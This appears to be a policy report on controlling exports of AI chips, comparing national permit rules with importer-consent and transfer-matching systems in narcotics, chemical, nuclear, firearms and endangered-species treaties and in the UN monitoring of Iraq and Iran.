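Malaysia became a large market for AI data centres and a suspected route for chips to China. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin would need a permit. The ministry relied on a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on Malaysia's control list if the trader knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. The trader must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

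The rule gives the Malaysian government a say over the retransfer of chips, but no veto over chips arriving for use in Malaysian data centres. Retransfer is usually where the original exporter loses track of the chips. Together with American figures for chips sent to Malaysia, a complete set of exit permits would show roughly how many should still be there. But a smuggler will not apply for a permit, and because the rule depends on what a trader suspects, an honest but careless trader can neglect to ask questions. The United States did not treat the rule as sufficient, and in November 2026 BIS imposed its own licence requirement on chips for Malaysia and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion.

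In August 2023 India's foreign trade directorate restricted imports of laptops, tablets, small desktop computers and servers, and that November it began issuing import authorisations through an online system. Officials cited security and the wish to build up domestic manufacturing. The restriction was not aimed at AI chips, but it covers many of them because companies often import accelerators already installed in servers. Accelerator boards shipped separately may enter under another customs heading and need no authorisation.

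India can therefore refuse an AI server, but it decides by importer, quantity and value, and one authorisation can cover many consignments. Importers may also bring in up to 20 units per consignment without a licence for purposes such as research and testing, which amounts to 160 chips if each server has eight accelerators. No American rule makes an export licence depend on the Indian authorisation, so the two governments have no reason to hold copies of each other's decisions, as with the NDRC's approvals.

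### Whose permission counts?

Importing countries have objected more to needing US consent than to lacking a veto of their own. US partners and allies protested against the Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it, according to Morrison Foerster. Scholars at Fudan University state the complaint most fully, arguing that countries may come to depend on White House approval to build critical digital infrastructure or train their own leading AI models. They object in particular to inspections. If American officials can enter a foreign data centre and read its operating logs, the host country loses some of its authority over the site.

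The Fudan article comes from a country that the controls target, so its authors have an interest in persuading others to resist them. But American officials have barely disputed its central point. The Biden White House called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". It told other countries that the restrictions would rarely affect them, because close allies faced no limit and most orders were small enough to need no licence.

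Under Trump, the Commerce Department called the Biden framework "burdensome" and launched a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology. In November 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) restated the aim as "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. Both administrations in effect offered generous access but not independence from Washington. Washington exempted the UAE by rule in July and added licence requirements for Malaysia by rule in November, and it could reverse either decision the same way.

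Requiring the importing government's approval would not by itself resolve this complaint, because it lets a government refuse chips, while the governments that complain want to be sure of getting them. It could help with the narrower objection to inspections if the host government had to agree to each visit or took part in it.

The table sets out the arrangements by country, with the NDRC's approval included for comparison.

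| Country | Form of consent | Legal basis | What is on record | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: NDRC approval | Veto | Chinese import controls, with unpublished criteria | Approved purchases, presumably by buyer and quantity | Chinese authorities |
| China: End-User Statement | Veto, unless BIS grants an exception | US export regulations | End user, end use, quantity and value | Commerce ministry, exporter and, on request, BIS |
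| India | Veto over complete servers, usually not by shipment | Import restriction of August 2023 | Importer, quantity and value | Indian trade and customs authorities |
| Malaysia | None on arrival; permit for exit and transit | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | Notified exports and transits of US-made AI chips | Malaysian authorities |
| Saudi Arabia | Promises by the government and by Humain | Government assurances and US approval conditions, both unpublished | Humain's reports on security and use | BIS |
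| UAE | Promises; no US licence for approved recipients since July 2026 | US rule of July 2026 and earlier approval conditions | Customs filings and any company reports still due | US authorities |
| Middle-tier countries under the Diffusion Rule | Promise in return for a doubled quota | US rule of January 2025, never enforced and now mostly rescinded | Processing power licensed to each country | The public |
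| Hosts of very large data centres under the 2026 draft | A part in the approval process, possibly amounting to a veto | US draft, withdrawn in March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

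## How do existing treaties require the importing state's consent?

Since the 1920s, governments have required international shipments of narcotic drugs to be approved by both the exporting and the importing government. An exporting government may not license a shipment of morphine until it has seen a certificate from the importing government. The importing government must later report how much arrived, and all of a country's imports count against a yearly ceiling. No other treaty combines consent with a quantity limit in this way, although the rules for endangered species, firearms, Cold War technology and nuclear equipment have used parts of the same procedure. Traffickers, officials and sometimes governments have evaded each of these controls.

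### One shipment of morphine

Britain controlled its drug trade with import certificates during the First World War, and the League of Nations' opium committee recommended the method to all governments in 1921. The League's *Studies and Documents Regarding the Working of the System of Import Certificates* (1935) says that a convention signed in Geneva in 1925 made the method binding. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs consolidated nine earlier treaties and agreements, according to the law professor Boister's *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*. Its amended version had 186 parties in November 2024, according to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the independent body that monitors it.

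Article 31 of the convention (United Nations, 1964) sets out the procedure. Suppose a hospital supplier in Chile orders morphine from a manufacturer in France. The supplier first gets an import certificate from the Chilean authorities and sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then applies to the French authorities for an export authorisation, which they may not issue without seeing the certificate. The authorisation gives the drug, the quantity, both companies' names and addresses, and a deadline for the export. It also gives the import certificate's number, date and issuing office, so anyone who holds one document can find the other.

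One copy of the authorisation travels with the morphine, and the French government sends another to the Chilean government. When the morphine arrives, the Chilean authorities write the amount received on the authorisation and return it to France. They must also return it if nothing has arrived by the deadline. France therefore finds out about a missing shipment without asking. BIS has no comparable statement from Beijing for the H200s it licensed.

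Article 31 also covers drugs in transit and in storage. A country that the morphine passes through must see a copy of the authorisation, and if it allows a change of destination, it must treat the change as a new export. Exporters may send drugs to a bonded warehouse, where goods wait before clearing customs, only if the importing government has approved this on the certificate. Each withdrawal needs its own permit.

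The convention also lets a state have part of its territory treated separately for import certificates and estimates. This addresses the problem that Hong Kong and mainland China have separate customs borders, and INCB lists the two separately in its trade figures. Under a similar rule for AI chips, an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse would count as a Hong Kong import, and moving it to the mainland would require a second pair of documents.

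The procedure is weak at the start because the import certificate reaches the exporting government through the two companies. The governments need not contact each other directly until France sends its copy of the authorisation, by which time the morphine may have left. The League of Nations committee saw this danger in 1935 and recommended that the importing authority send a duplicate certificate directly to the exporting authority, but the 1961 text does not require this. INCB now runs an online system through which governments can exchange electronic authorisations, partly to reduce fraud, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people across the globe* (2026).

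### A ceiling that the importer proposes

Each government sends INCB a yearly estimate for every drug. The total is a sum:

estimate = medical and scientific consumption + use in making other drugs + additions to special government stocks + the amount needed to bring ordinary stocks up to their year-end target

A country might expect its patients to use 100 kilograms of a drug and its factories to turn another 50 kilograms into other medicines. If it also wants to raise its stock from 30 kilograms to 40, its estimate is 160 kilograms. Exporting governments may not knowingly allow exports to that country to exceed its estimate, not counting drugs that it will re-export.

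Home production makes the limit harder to enforce. If the country makes 60 kilograms, it should import only 100. But Article 31 requires exporting governments to check their shipments against the full 160, so they could send 60 kilograms too much without breaching that article. A separate article limits the total of manufacture and imports. INCB checks that limit using the figures governments submit, and deducts any excess from the following year's allowance. If a country's imports alone exceed its ceiling, INCB can notify the exporting governments, which must then stop authorising shipments of that drug for the rest of the year. They may resume if the country submits a higher estimate, or make an exception for drugs they consider essential for treating the sick.

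The importing government writes its own estimate and can raise it during the year if it explains why. Under the 1961 text, INCB could question the estimate but could change it only with that government's consent. A 1972 amendment allows INCB to publish its own figure if the two disagree. INCB also sets an estimate for any country that fails to send one, including countries outside the convention, so a government cannot avoid the ceiling by not submitting an estimate. The UN Information Service attributes the system's success to this universal coverage.

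The military is largely exempt. Governments may keep special stocks, mainly for their armed forces, and the International Narcotics Control Board may neither ask them to justify these stocks nor question the related statistics. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would exclude some of the chips that the other parties most want to count.

INCB also depends on governments to send their figures. For 2023, 158 of 214 governments submitted all four quarterly reports on drug imports and exports, and 42 submitted none. Most countries that trade large amounts do report, but INCB is particularly concerned about the quality of data from major producers and manufacturers.

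A ceiling that is too low also does harm. Patients in many poorer countries cannot get enough morphine, even though the world has enough raw material to make it. INCB (2026) suggests that one cause may be that governments underestimate their countries' medical needs.

### Half a million notices

The rule for precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs, is weaker. Under a 1988 convention, an importing government can ask to be told about shipments before they leave, and 122 governments had done so by November 2024. The exporting government must then send a notice, but it does not have to wait for an answer. This is notification, in the terms used earlier, although exporting governments often stop shipments when the importer objects.

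Since 2006, governments have exchanged these notices through the website PEN Online. In the year to November 2024, 65 exporting countries and territories sent about 34,400 notices, according to INCB's report on precursors. Importing governments objected to about 2,750 of them, or 8%, up from 5% the year before. Most objections were over paperwork, and most of the shipments objected to later went ahead if nobody found evidence of a crime. The objection rate is therefore a poor measure of attempted diversion. Volume was similar in 2025, when UN News (2026) reported more than 34,000 planned shipments.

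Importing governments have opened about 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since the system began, leaving about 75,000 unread, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). If an exporter treats silence as permission, an unread notice has the same effect as an approval.

When officials do read the notices, they can stop shipments. In May 2024 Kenya objected to a shipment from India of 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that traffickers turn into methamphetamine, because Kenya had issued no import permit. In March 2025 governments used the system to stop three tons of a chemical, enough to make 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The chemical had come under international control only three months earlier.

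### A forged permit and an inflated estimate

In January 2024 France notified Libya of a shipment of 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine and 500 kilograms of ephedrine, a related decongestant. Neither the French exporter nor the Libyan importer appeared to have traded in these chemicals before. Libyan officials found that the import permit was forged and objected before France's deadline. But the French authorities had already released the shipment because of an earlier email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry. The chemicals never reached Libya, and INCB believes they were diverted inside the European Union.

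Libya had no legitimate need for either chemical in raw form, so the order should have looked suspicious even with a genuine permit. Governments send estimates of their yearly needs for these chemicals to INCB, but exporters use the estimates only as a guide. Some estimates for more than 45 countries and territories are over ten years old.

Traffickers seem to have helped inflate Romania's estimate of how much ephedrine it needed. The country's stated yearly need for raw ephedrine rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight tons in 2022. In 2023 police in four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. A Romanian company had supplied the group with tablets designed to make the ephedrine easy to extract. Romania then cut its stated need to zero. INCB thinks the company's orders may explain the increase. If so, a foreign exporter who checked the estimate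 would have been reassured by a figure that the traffickers had helped to produce.

INCB has no count of forged permits. It reports that over five years it helped governments with 73 cases where they needed to verify import and export authorisations for psychotropic substances, which include sedatives and stimulants. This figure covers only cases where someone asked for help.

INCB still considers the system a success. It describes diversion of legally produced drugs as "very low" and says that diversion of psychotropic substances has "virtually stopped". INCB runs the system and has an interest in presenting it as successful, but traffickers' behaviour partly supports its view, because many now avoid controlled chemicals altogether. Of the 147 substances in incidents that governments reported through INCB's alert system in the year to November 2024, only 18 were under international control.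 The controls may therefore have made legal trade a poor source for traffickers while doing much less to reduce the supply of illegal drugs. Chip buyers can also switch to products outside the controls, as the Chinese orders for millions of weaker Nvidia graphics cards suggest.

### Species, guns, computers and reactors

The table compares the drug rules with four other systems.

| System | What the exporting government needs first | Does the importing government confirm arrival? | Is there a limit on the total? |
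|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotic drugs, 1961 convention | Import certificate | Yes, with the amount, for every shipment | Yes, the yearly estimate |
| Drug precursors, 1988 convention | Nothing, but it must send a notice if the importer has asked for one | No | No, estimates are only a guide |
| Most endangered species, CITES | Evidence that the importing state has granted a permit | No | Only for some species |
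| Firearms Protocol | Import licence, and written non-objection from transit states | Only if the exporting state asks | No |
| CoCom | Import certificate | Yes, if the exporting state required it | No |
| Nuclear suppliers | Government assurance about use and retransfer | Depends on the agreement | No |

CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, divides the checks on a shipment between the exporting and importing states. For the species most at risk, listed in Appendix I, the exporting state checks that the animal was obtained legally and that the export will not harm the species' survival. The importing state checks that the recipient can house the animal and will not use it mainly for commercial purposes. The exporting state may not issue its permit until it is satisfied that the importing state has granted an import permit. Each government examines what it is best placed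 to know. In a chip agreement, the supplier could check the buyer's record abroad while the importing state inspected the data centre.

Under Article VII of CITES, the exporting state's certificate that an animal was bred in captivity replaces the usual permits, including the import permit, so a false certificate could remove the need for the importing state's approval. Between about 2009 and 2011, exporters in Guinea used this exemption to send chimpanzees to China with permits that described them as bred in captivity, although Guinea had no known facility for breeding them. CITES members suspended commercial trade with Guinea in 2013. In 2015, Guinean police arrested Ansoumane Doumbouya, who had headed the office that issued the permits, and a court later convicted him over fraudulent permits.

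Article 10 of the 2001 UN Firearms Protocol requires an exporting state to verify that the importing state has issued a licence and that each state along the route has stated in writing, before shipment, that it does not object. The importing state must confirm receipt if the exporting state asks. But the protocol does not apply to transactions between states, which excludes many of the largest arms transfers.

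Two cases from before the protocol took effect in 2005 show that documents from the importing state can be unreliable. In 2001 dealers used a forged purchase order from the Panamanian police to obtain more than 3,000 assault rifles from Nicaraguan police stocks. The ship, the *Otterloo*, took the rifles to Colombia, where a paramilitary group received them. Investigators from the Organization of American States found that Nicaraguan officials had not checked the order with Panama, which would have exposed the forgery. In 1999 Ukraine sent 68 tons of weapons to Burkina Faso after that country's defence ministry certified that they would stay there. A UN panel of experts reported in 2000 that the weapons had gone on to Liberia. The ministry would probably have confirmed the certificate if Ukraine had asked, because it had issued the certificate itself.

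The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom until 1994. CoCom created the procedure still used in the American certificates described earlier. The importer promised not to send the goods elsewhere without permission, and the exporting state could ask for a delivery verification, a customs certificate confirming that the goods had arrived.

CoCom's paperwork worked best among members that shared its aim, so smugglers went through other countries. In 1983 Richard Müller, a West German dealer, had a powerful American VAX computer sent to a company in South Africa, which was not a member, and then on towards the Soviet Union. Customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of it. The League of Nations committee had warned in the 1930s that drug traffickers' easiest route was through countries outside the certificate system. Even a perfect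 delivery verification would have helped little, because it proves only that goods entered a country, not that they stayed there.

Nuclear export rules mainly cover what happens after delivery. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates these rules, require the importing government to promise that it will not use the equipment or material for nuclear explosives. For the most sensitive items, the importing government must also get the supplier's consent before passing them on. These requirements give the importing state no new right to refuse a shipment.

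Governments have broken or stretched these promises themselves. India had promised Canada to use a Canadian-supplied research reactor only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. Supplier states formed the group in response. In 1986 Norway sold Romania 12.5 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need to run. Romania's government secretly passed it on to India, as the succeeding government later admitted.

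Suppliers also lose track of what they have sold, which makes their right to approve retransfers less useful. GAO reported in 2011 that the United States had no complete inventory of its nuclear material overseas. An official review in 1993 had verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium abroad.

### When consent was more than paperwork

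Kenya and Libya each disowned a permit for the same kind of chemical in the same year, but only Kenya's objection is known to have reached the exporter in time. In the Libyan case, French officials accepted an answer that came by email, outside the official system, and did not wait for the one inside it. Better paper or stamps on the permit would not have helped, because the officials were relying on the email. For consent to stop a shipment, the exporting government has to hold the goods until it gets an answer through a channel that traders cannot use.

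A direct channel is useless if the official at the other end is part of the scheme, as in Guinea. The quantity limit can help in such cases, because false orders use up the country's allowance and add to a total that others can question. INCB could see Romania's eightfold increase before the police acted. But someone outside the importing government has to be able to challenge the figures, and INCB's experience with outdated and inflated estimates suggests that the right to ask is not enough without staff and data.

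Whether these systems work probably depends most on the importing government's own interests. Kenya has good reason to keep methamphetamine ingredients out, so its veto serves both Kenya and the exporter. Romania's government in 1986 wanted to resell the heavy water, so its promise gave no protection. None of these systems could make a government report honestly on a transfer it wanted to hide. At best, they gave other states a dated, signed statement to use as evidence against that government later.

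It is hard to say how much requiring the importing state's consent has reduced diversion. Seizures, journalists and investigators have revealed some failures, but nobody can count the shipments that traffickers never attempted because they expected a refusal.

### Where chips are different

A yearly ceiling on imports can limit a country's supply of morphine because patients use the drug up, and only unused stocks carry over to the next year. Chips work for years, so a country could stay under the same kind of ceiling while its computing power grew every year. An AI agreement would instead need to limit the chips a country holds, which would require checking which ones it had scrapped. CITES and the drug convention offer no model for proving that an old chip has been destroyed.

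Computing power has no equivalent of medical need against which to judge imports, because an AI developer can use almost any number of chips. INCB can compare a country's morphine estimate with its population, hospitals and past use, and zero was plainly the right figure for raw ephedrine in Libya. For chips, the parties would have to negotiate the ceiling politically, as they would in an arms treaty, and no official could tell from the number alone that an application for 100,000 chips was suspicious.

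Consent also covers less when people can use the goods remotely. A doctor in Brazil cannot give a patient morphine that is in a warehouse in Portugal, but a company in Brazil can train a model on chips in Portugal. The importing state's approval would determine where the hardware goes but not who uses it. BIS addressed this in its H200 rule by asking for lists of remote users, a provision that none of the older treaties needed.

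The biggest difference is the importing state's incentive. Most governments try to keep illegal drugs and smuggled guns out of their countries, but under an agreement that limited computing power, the government issuing the import certificate might be the one with the most to gain from extra chips. Its position would then be closer to Romania's in 1986 than to Kenya's in 2024.

In some ways, chips are easier to control than drugs. Criminals in Afghanistan make methamphetamine ingredients from ephedra, a wild plant, but making an advanced accelerator requires a factory that costs billions of dollars. Each accelerator can also carry its own serial number, so an import certificate could list the exact chips in a shipment and an inspector could later look for them in the data centre. A drug inspector cannot tell one kilogram of morphine from another once someone has repackaged it.

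## How do inspectors use reports from both sides of a transfer?

An international inspectorate can check a shipment it never saw if the exporting and importing governments each report it. The inspectorate compares the two reports, a process called transfer matching, and asks the governments to explain any difference. The importing government's consent can't replace its report, because it consents before the goods move. Under the narcotics convention, the importing government later records what arrived, but it sends that record to the exporting government rather than to an inspector.

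Inspectors have compared exporters' and importers' reports for nuclear material, chemicals that can be used in weapons, and Iraq's purchases of goods with both civilian and military uses. For Iran's nuclear purchases, governments instead set up a committee to examine each sale before it went ahead.

| System | Exporting side | Importing side | Can inspectors visit the goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Notice before shipment | Notice by the day it takes responsibility | Yes, in states with a safeguards agreement |
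| Most dangerous chemicals | Notice before shipment, then a yearly declaration | The same | Yes, at declared facilities |
| Other listed chemicals | Yearly totals | Yearly totals | Only at some chemical plants |
| Iraq, from 1996 | Notice before shipment | Notice before shipment | Yes, anywhere in Iraq, but not from December 1998 to November 2002 |
| Iran, 2016 to 2025 | Proposal before shipment | Signed end-use certificate and a vote | Yes, by the IAEA or the exporting state, depending on the item |

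### Weighing uranium twice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a government must notify the IAEA of any large export, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The notice gives the material's quantity, composition, destination and expected dates, so inspectors can measure the material and seal the containers before shipment. The importing government sends its own notice no later than the day it takes responsibility for the material.

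An export counts as large if it exceeds one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4% therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. A tonne of natural uranium counts as only 0.1. The United States applies the same threshold to its companies. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, they must tell the commission in writing before exporting more than one effective kilogram to a state without nuclear weapons.

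The two governments agree on when responsibility for the material passes from one to the other, which can be no later than its arrival. Countries the material only travels through never become responsible for it. As a result, exactly one government has to account for a shipment at any time.

The standard agreement does not bind states with nuclear weapons, which include some of the largest exporters, so the IAEA might have had only the importer's report of their exports. In July 1974 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States offered to send the IAEA information on their exports and imports of nuclear material, according to the agency's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*.

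The shipping and receiving plants weigh and analyse the material separately, and their results rarely agree exactly. Suppose the shipping plant measures 500.0 kilograms of uranium and the receiving plant measures 498.6 kilograms. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 kilograms, their difference has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 kilograms. The 1.4-kilogram gap is twice that, which would occur by chance about one time in twenty. An inspector would recheck the scales, samples and seals, but could not conclude that uranium had been stolen. Someone who took 0.3 kilograms from every shipment would stay within the measurement error, so inspectors also add up the differences over many shipments to see whether they all fall in the same direction.

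The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that governments have been able to adopt since 1997, extends reporting to equipment such as centrifuge parts and to materials such as heavy water. Exporting governments report these sales every quarter. Importing governments report nothing unless the IAEA asks them to confirm a particular export, and then they have 60 days to answer. This saves paperwork, but the importing government learns from the request which purchase the IAEA already knows about. A government with several purchases to hide could admit to that one and conceal the rest.

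A purchase by Iran shows both the main weakness of this system and its value. In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds from China, but it did not tell the IAEA until 2003, so for twelve years the agency had no pair of reports to compare. Iran argued that the uranium, which came to only 0.13 effective kilograms, was too little to require a report, but the IAEA disagreed. When inspectors examined the containers, they found that 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, were missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges. By comparing the amount that had arrived with the amount that was left, inspectors found a discrepancy that helped to expose secret enrichment work.

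### Seven in ten chemical records disagree

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a list of chemicals that includes nerve and blister agents, which the UK government says have very few peaceful uses. At least 30 days before one member state sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate. Both declare the transfer again in their yearly reports. According to OPCW (2025), 17 states declared 29 such transfers for 2023. Both sides reported 28 of them, and only the recipient reported the other.

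The records for Schedules 2 and 3, which include many industrial chemicals, are much worse. Governments declare only the total amount of each chemical they exported to and imported from each country over the year, not each shipment. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy arises when the two governments' totals differ by more than a threshold, or when one declares a trade above the threshold and the other declares nothing. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and between one kilogram and one tonne for Schedule 2 chemicals.

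| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 (71%) | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

The rate hardly changed in four years, although the OPCW writes to governments about their discrepancies and supplies a form for explaining them. Most of the causes listed in the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are mundane. Officials enter litres as kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes" in a country where the comma is a decimal point. One government counts the full weight of a mixture and the other counts only the listed chemical in it. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's total for one year and the importer's total for the next, which causes a discrepancy in both years. Exporters name a country that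 the goods only passed through, and governments may not know about shipments to their own free ports.

Members had no agreed definition of "import" and "export" until 2008, when, according to the WTO, they adopted one for their declarations to reduce the number of mismatches.

The OPCW's guidance gives an example of how a discrepancy can disappear from the statistics before anyone has fully explained it. One state declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, and the other declares imports of 20. The gap of 35 tonnes exceeds the threshold, so the OPCW asks both states about it. The exporter finds that 20 tonnes were a different chemical and corrects its figure to 35 tonnes. The remaining gap of 15 tonnes is below the threshold, so the OPCW no longer treats it as a discrepancy.

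With so many errors, a mismatch is weak evidence of wrongdoing. If ten of the 567 discrepancies for 2023 hid a diversion, an investigator who checked one discrepancy at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding a diversion. The OPCW's yearly report omits how many discrepancies governments have resolved and how many turned out to be suspicious, so outsiders can't judge whether comparing the two sides' reports has ever exposed wrongdoing.

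Inspectors of the chemical industry mostly see plants rather than shipments. In 2024 they went to 42 of the 229 Schedule 2 sites open to inspection and 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites. They recommended that governments add information to their declarations after 108 of that year's 200 industrial inspections. A company that only trades in these chemicals, without making or using them, does not have to declare its premises as a facility, so imported stock can sit in a warehouse that no inspector is due to visit.

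Matching also misses chemicals that are not on the schedules. Between 2014 and 2016, Belgian companies shipped isopropanol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of the nerve agent sarin, to Syria without the required licences. Isopropanol is not on any schedule, so neither country had to declare the sales to the OPCW.

### Iraq had to report its own purchases

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked that it complied. In Resolution 1051 of March 1996, the Council added a system for monitoring Iraq's trade in dual-use goods. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995), which contains the rules, says the system was "not a regime for international licensing". For most goods, the inspectors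 received information about transfers but could not veto them.

Iraq reported a planned purchase to a joint office of the two inspectorates, which gave the purchase a unique number. Iraq passed the number to the supplier, and the supplier's government sent a separate notice before the goods left. The number let the office match the two forms even if they described the goods differently. Inspectors tagged equipment after it arrived and could check it later at the factory or laboratory that had ordered it. Copies of the paperwork had to travel with each item from the border to that site.

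The rules also covered common ways of evading such a system. If goods in transit or in a bonded warehouse were redirected to Iraq, the country holding them had to tell the joint office. If Iraq bought more of something than its civilian industry could use, the office could advise every government against new sales. If inspectors found an item that should have appeared in a notice but had not, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a banned purpose, and it could be destroyed. The OPCW has no rule under which a missing record counts against a state without further proof.

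Between 1996 and 1998, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports in banned programmes, according to *Iraq's Procurement Activities* by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. The inspectors did find dual-use goods that Iraq had never reported. Iraqi officials said factories had bought these goods on the "local market" from private traders who had imported them.

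The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Suppliers' governments kept sending notices, and Iraq kept writing its own but did not send them. In those years a state trading company imported at least 380 missile engines through private firms, for missiles that UNMOVIC later ruled were banned. Matching the two sides' reports would not have caught these imports, because Iraq was not sending its reports and a foreign company that broke a UN embargo had no reason to tell its own government.

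UNMOVIC (2006) concluded that the trade monitoring had given "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq did not divert the goods. UNMOVIC had helped to run the system it was judging, but later searches support its conclusion. American-led investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons after the 2003 invasion. They could not tell how much of this was due to trade monitoring rather than to sanctions, bombing and general inspections.

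Supplier records had already helped inspectors in Iraq before 1996. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) describes how inspectors traced the original packaging of bacterial growth media to the company that had sold the media, which told them the types and amounts sold. The inspectors used these figures to press Iraq until it disclosed parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995. A supplier's list of serial numbers also helped them account for Iraq's missiles.

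Iraq knew that some of its suppliers were talking to the inspectors, but not which ones or what they had said. As a result, it often named suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of. Comparing Iraq's account with the suppliers' accounts worked partly because Iraq could not adjust its story to match. The IAEA gives up some of this advantage when it asks an importer to confirm a particular export.

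The inspectors' records lost much of their value once nobody could visit the sites. UNMOVIC knew of about 7,900 monitored items that had been at 109 Iraqi sites, but after the war it could not determine where all the missing ones had gone (UNMOVIC, 2005).

### A vote for Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and set up a procurement channel, which every government had to use before selling Iran listed nuclear or dual-use goods.

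The exporting state submitted a proposal to the Security Council, and a working group reviewed it. The group's members were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and Iran itself. *Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gave each member a vote, and any member could block a proposal by rejecting it. Two members could then refer the proposal to a higher committee, but the same states, including Iran, sat on that committee and had to agree unanimously. If nobody objected within 30 working days, the group recommended approval. The recommendation took effect unless the Security Council passed a resolution against it within five working days.

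Iran therefore had a veto as the importer, but it had little use for it because the government could already stop a purchase. A proposal could go forward only after an Iranian authority signed a certificate stating where and how the buyer would use the goods. The other members' votes restrained Iran's purchases. Iran's seat let it hear objections and argue with them, which may have made the arrangement easier to accept.

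The exporter's proposal included the certificate, so the group had one file on each sale rather than two independent accounts. Checks on the goods came after delivery. The IAEA could visit the places where Iran used specialised nuclear items, and the exporting state could verify the use of dual-use goods, with expert help if it asked.

The channel handled 52 proposals from five countries, according to Frazier's *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024). The Council approved 37 and turned down five, and the exporting states withdrew ten. Decisions took 50 days on average. Officials had expected many more requests, but banks were reluctant to deal with Iran and buyers could not get financing, according to the Washington Institute. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, its sanctions discouraged trade further. Exporting states had sent 37 of the 52 proposals by June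 2018, and sent only 15 in the following six years. The working group still met regularly. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) counts 99 meetings up to May 2025, the last five with no proposals to review.

Some sellers avoided the channel. *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel* (Lincy and Mostatabi, 2018) describes four shipments to Iran that the United Arab Emirates seized in 2016 and 2017. They contained tungsten, capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, all of which have nuclear uses. The United States also reported that carbon fibre and aluminium alloys, which Iran could have used in centrifuges, had arrived without approval. The UN asked the exporting countries for clarification. The UN relied on the manufacturing country to determine whether an item met the technical limits for control, and the Washington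 Institute criticised the lack of trustworthy ways to investigate. As far as the public record shows, customs officers and intelligence agencies found these goods without help from the channel's files.

In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered "snapback", a procedure in Resolution 2231 for restoring the earlier UN sanctions. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and the procurement channel closed under the resolution's terms. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid and held that the resolution expired on 18 October, which would also have closed the channel.

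### What would carry over to chips?

Inspectors would find chips easier to count than nuclear material. Two plants that weigh the same uranium get slightly different results, but both ends of a 10,000-chip shipment should count exactly 10,000, so inspectors need no allowance for measurement error. Counting chips also avoids the confusion that litres, mixtures and concentrations can cause. If both governments report serial numbers, inspectors can see which chips are missing as well as how many.

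Some of the chemical system's problems would remain. Some chips would still leave in December and arrive in January, so the two governments might record them in different years. Chips also often travel inside servers, so one government might record eight chips and the other a single computer. Free ports and transit points would still cause problems, as the H200s reported in Hong Kong suggest. The IAEA's rule on responsibility would help there, because the governments would have to agree beforehand when the importer became responsible for a chip.

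Serial numbers also make it easier for two reports to agree when nobody has looked at the goods. Nvidia could send the buyer a list of serial numbers with each delivery, and the buyer could copy it into its report to its government. If the exporter's report came from the same list, the two would match even if half the boxes were empty. The importing country's account would be independent only if its customs officers scanned the chips themselves without seeing the exporter's list. The inspectorate would also need to open some of the boxes.

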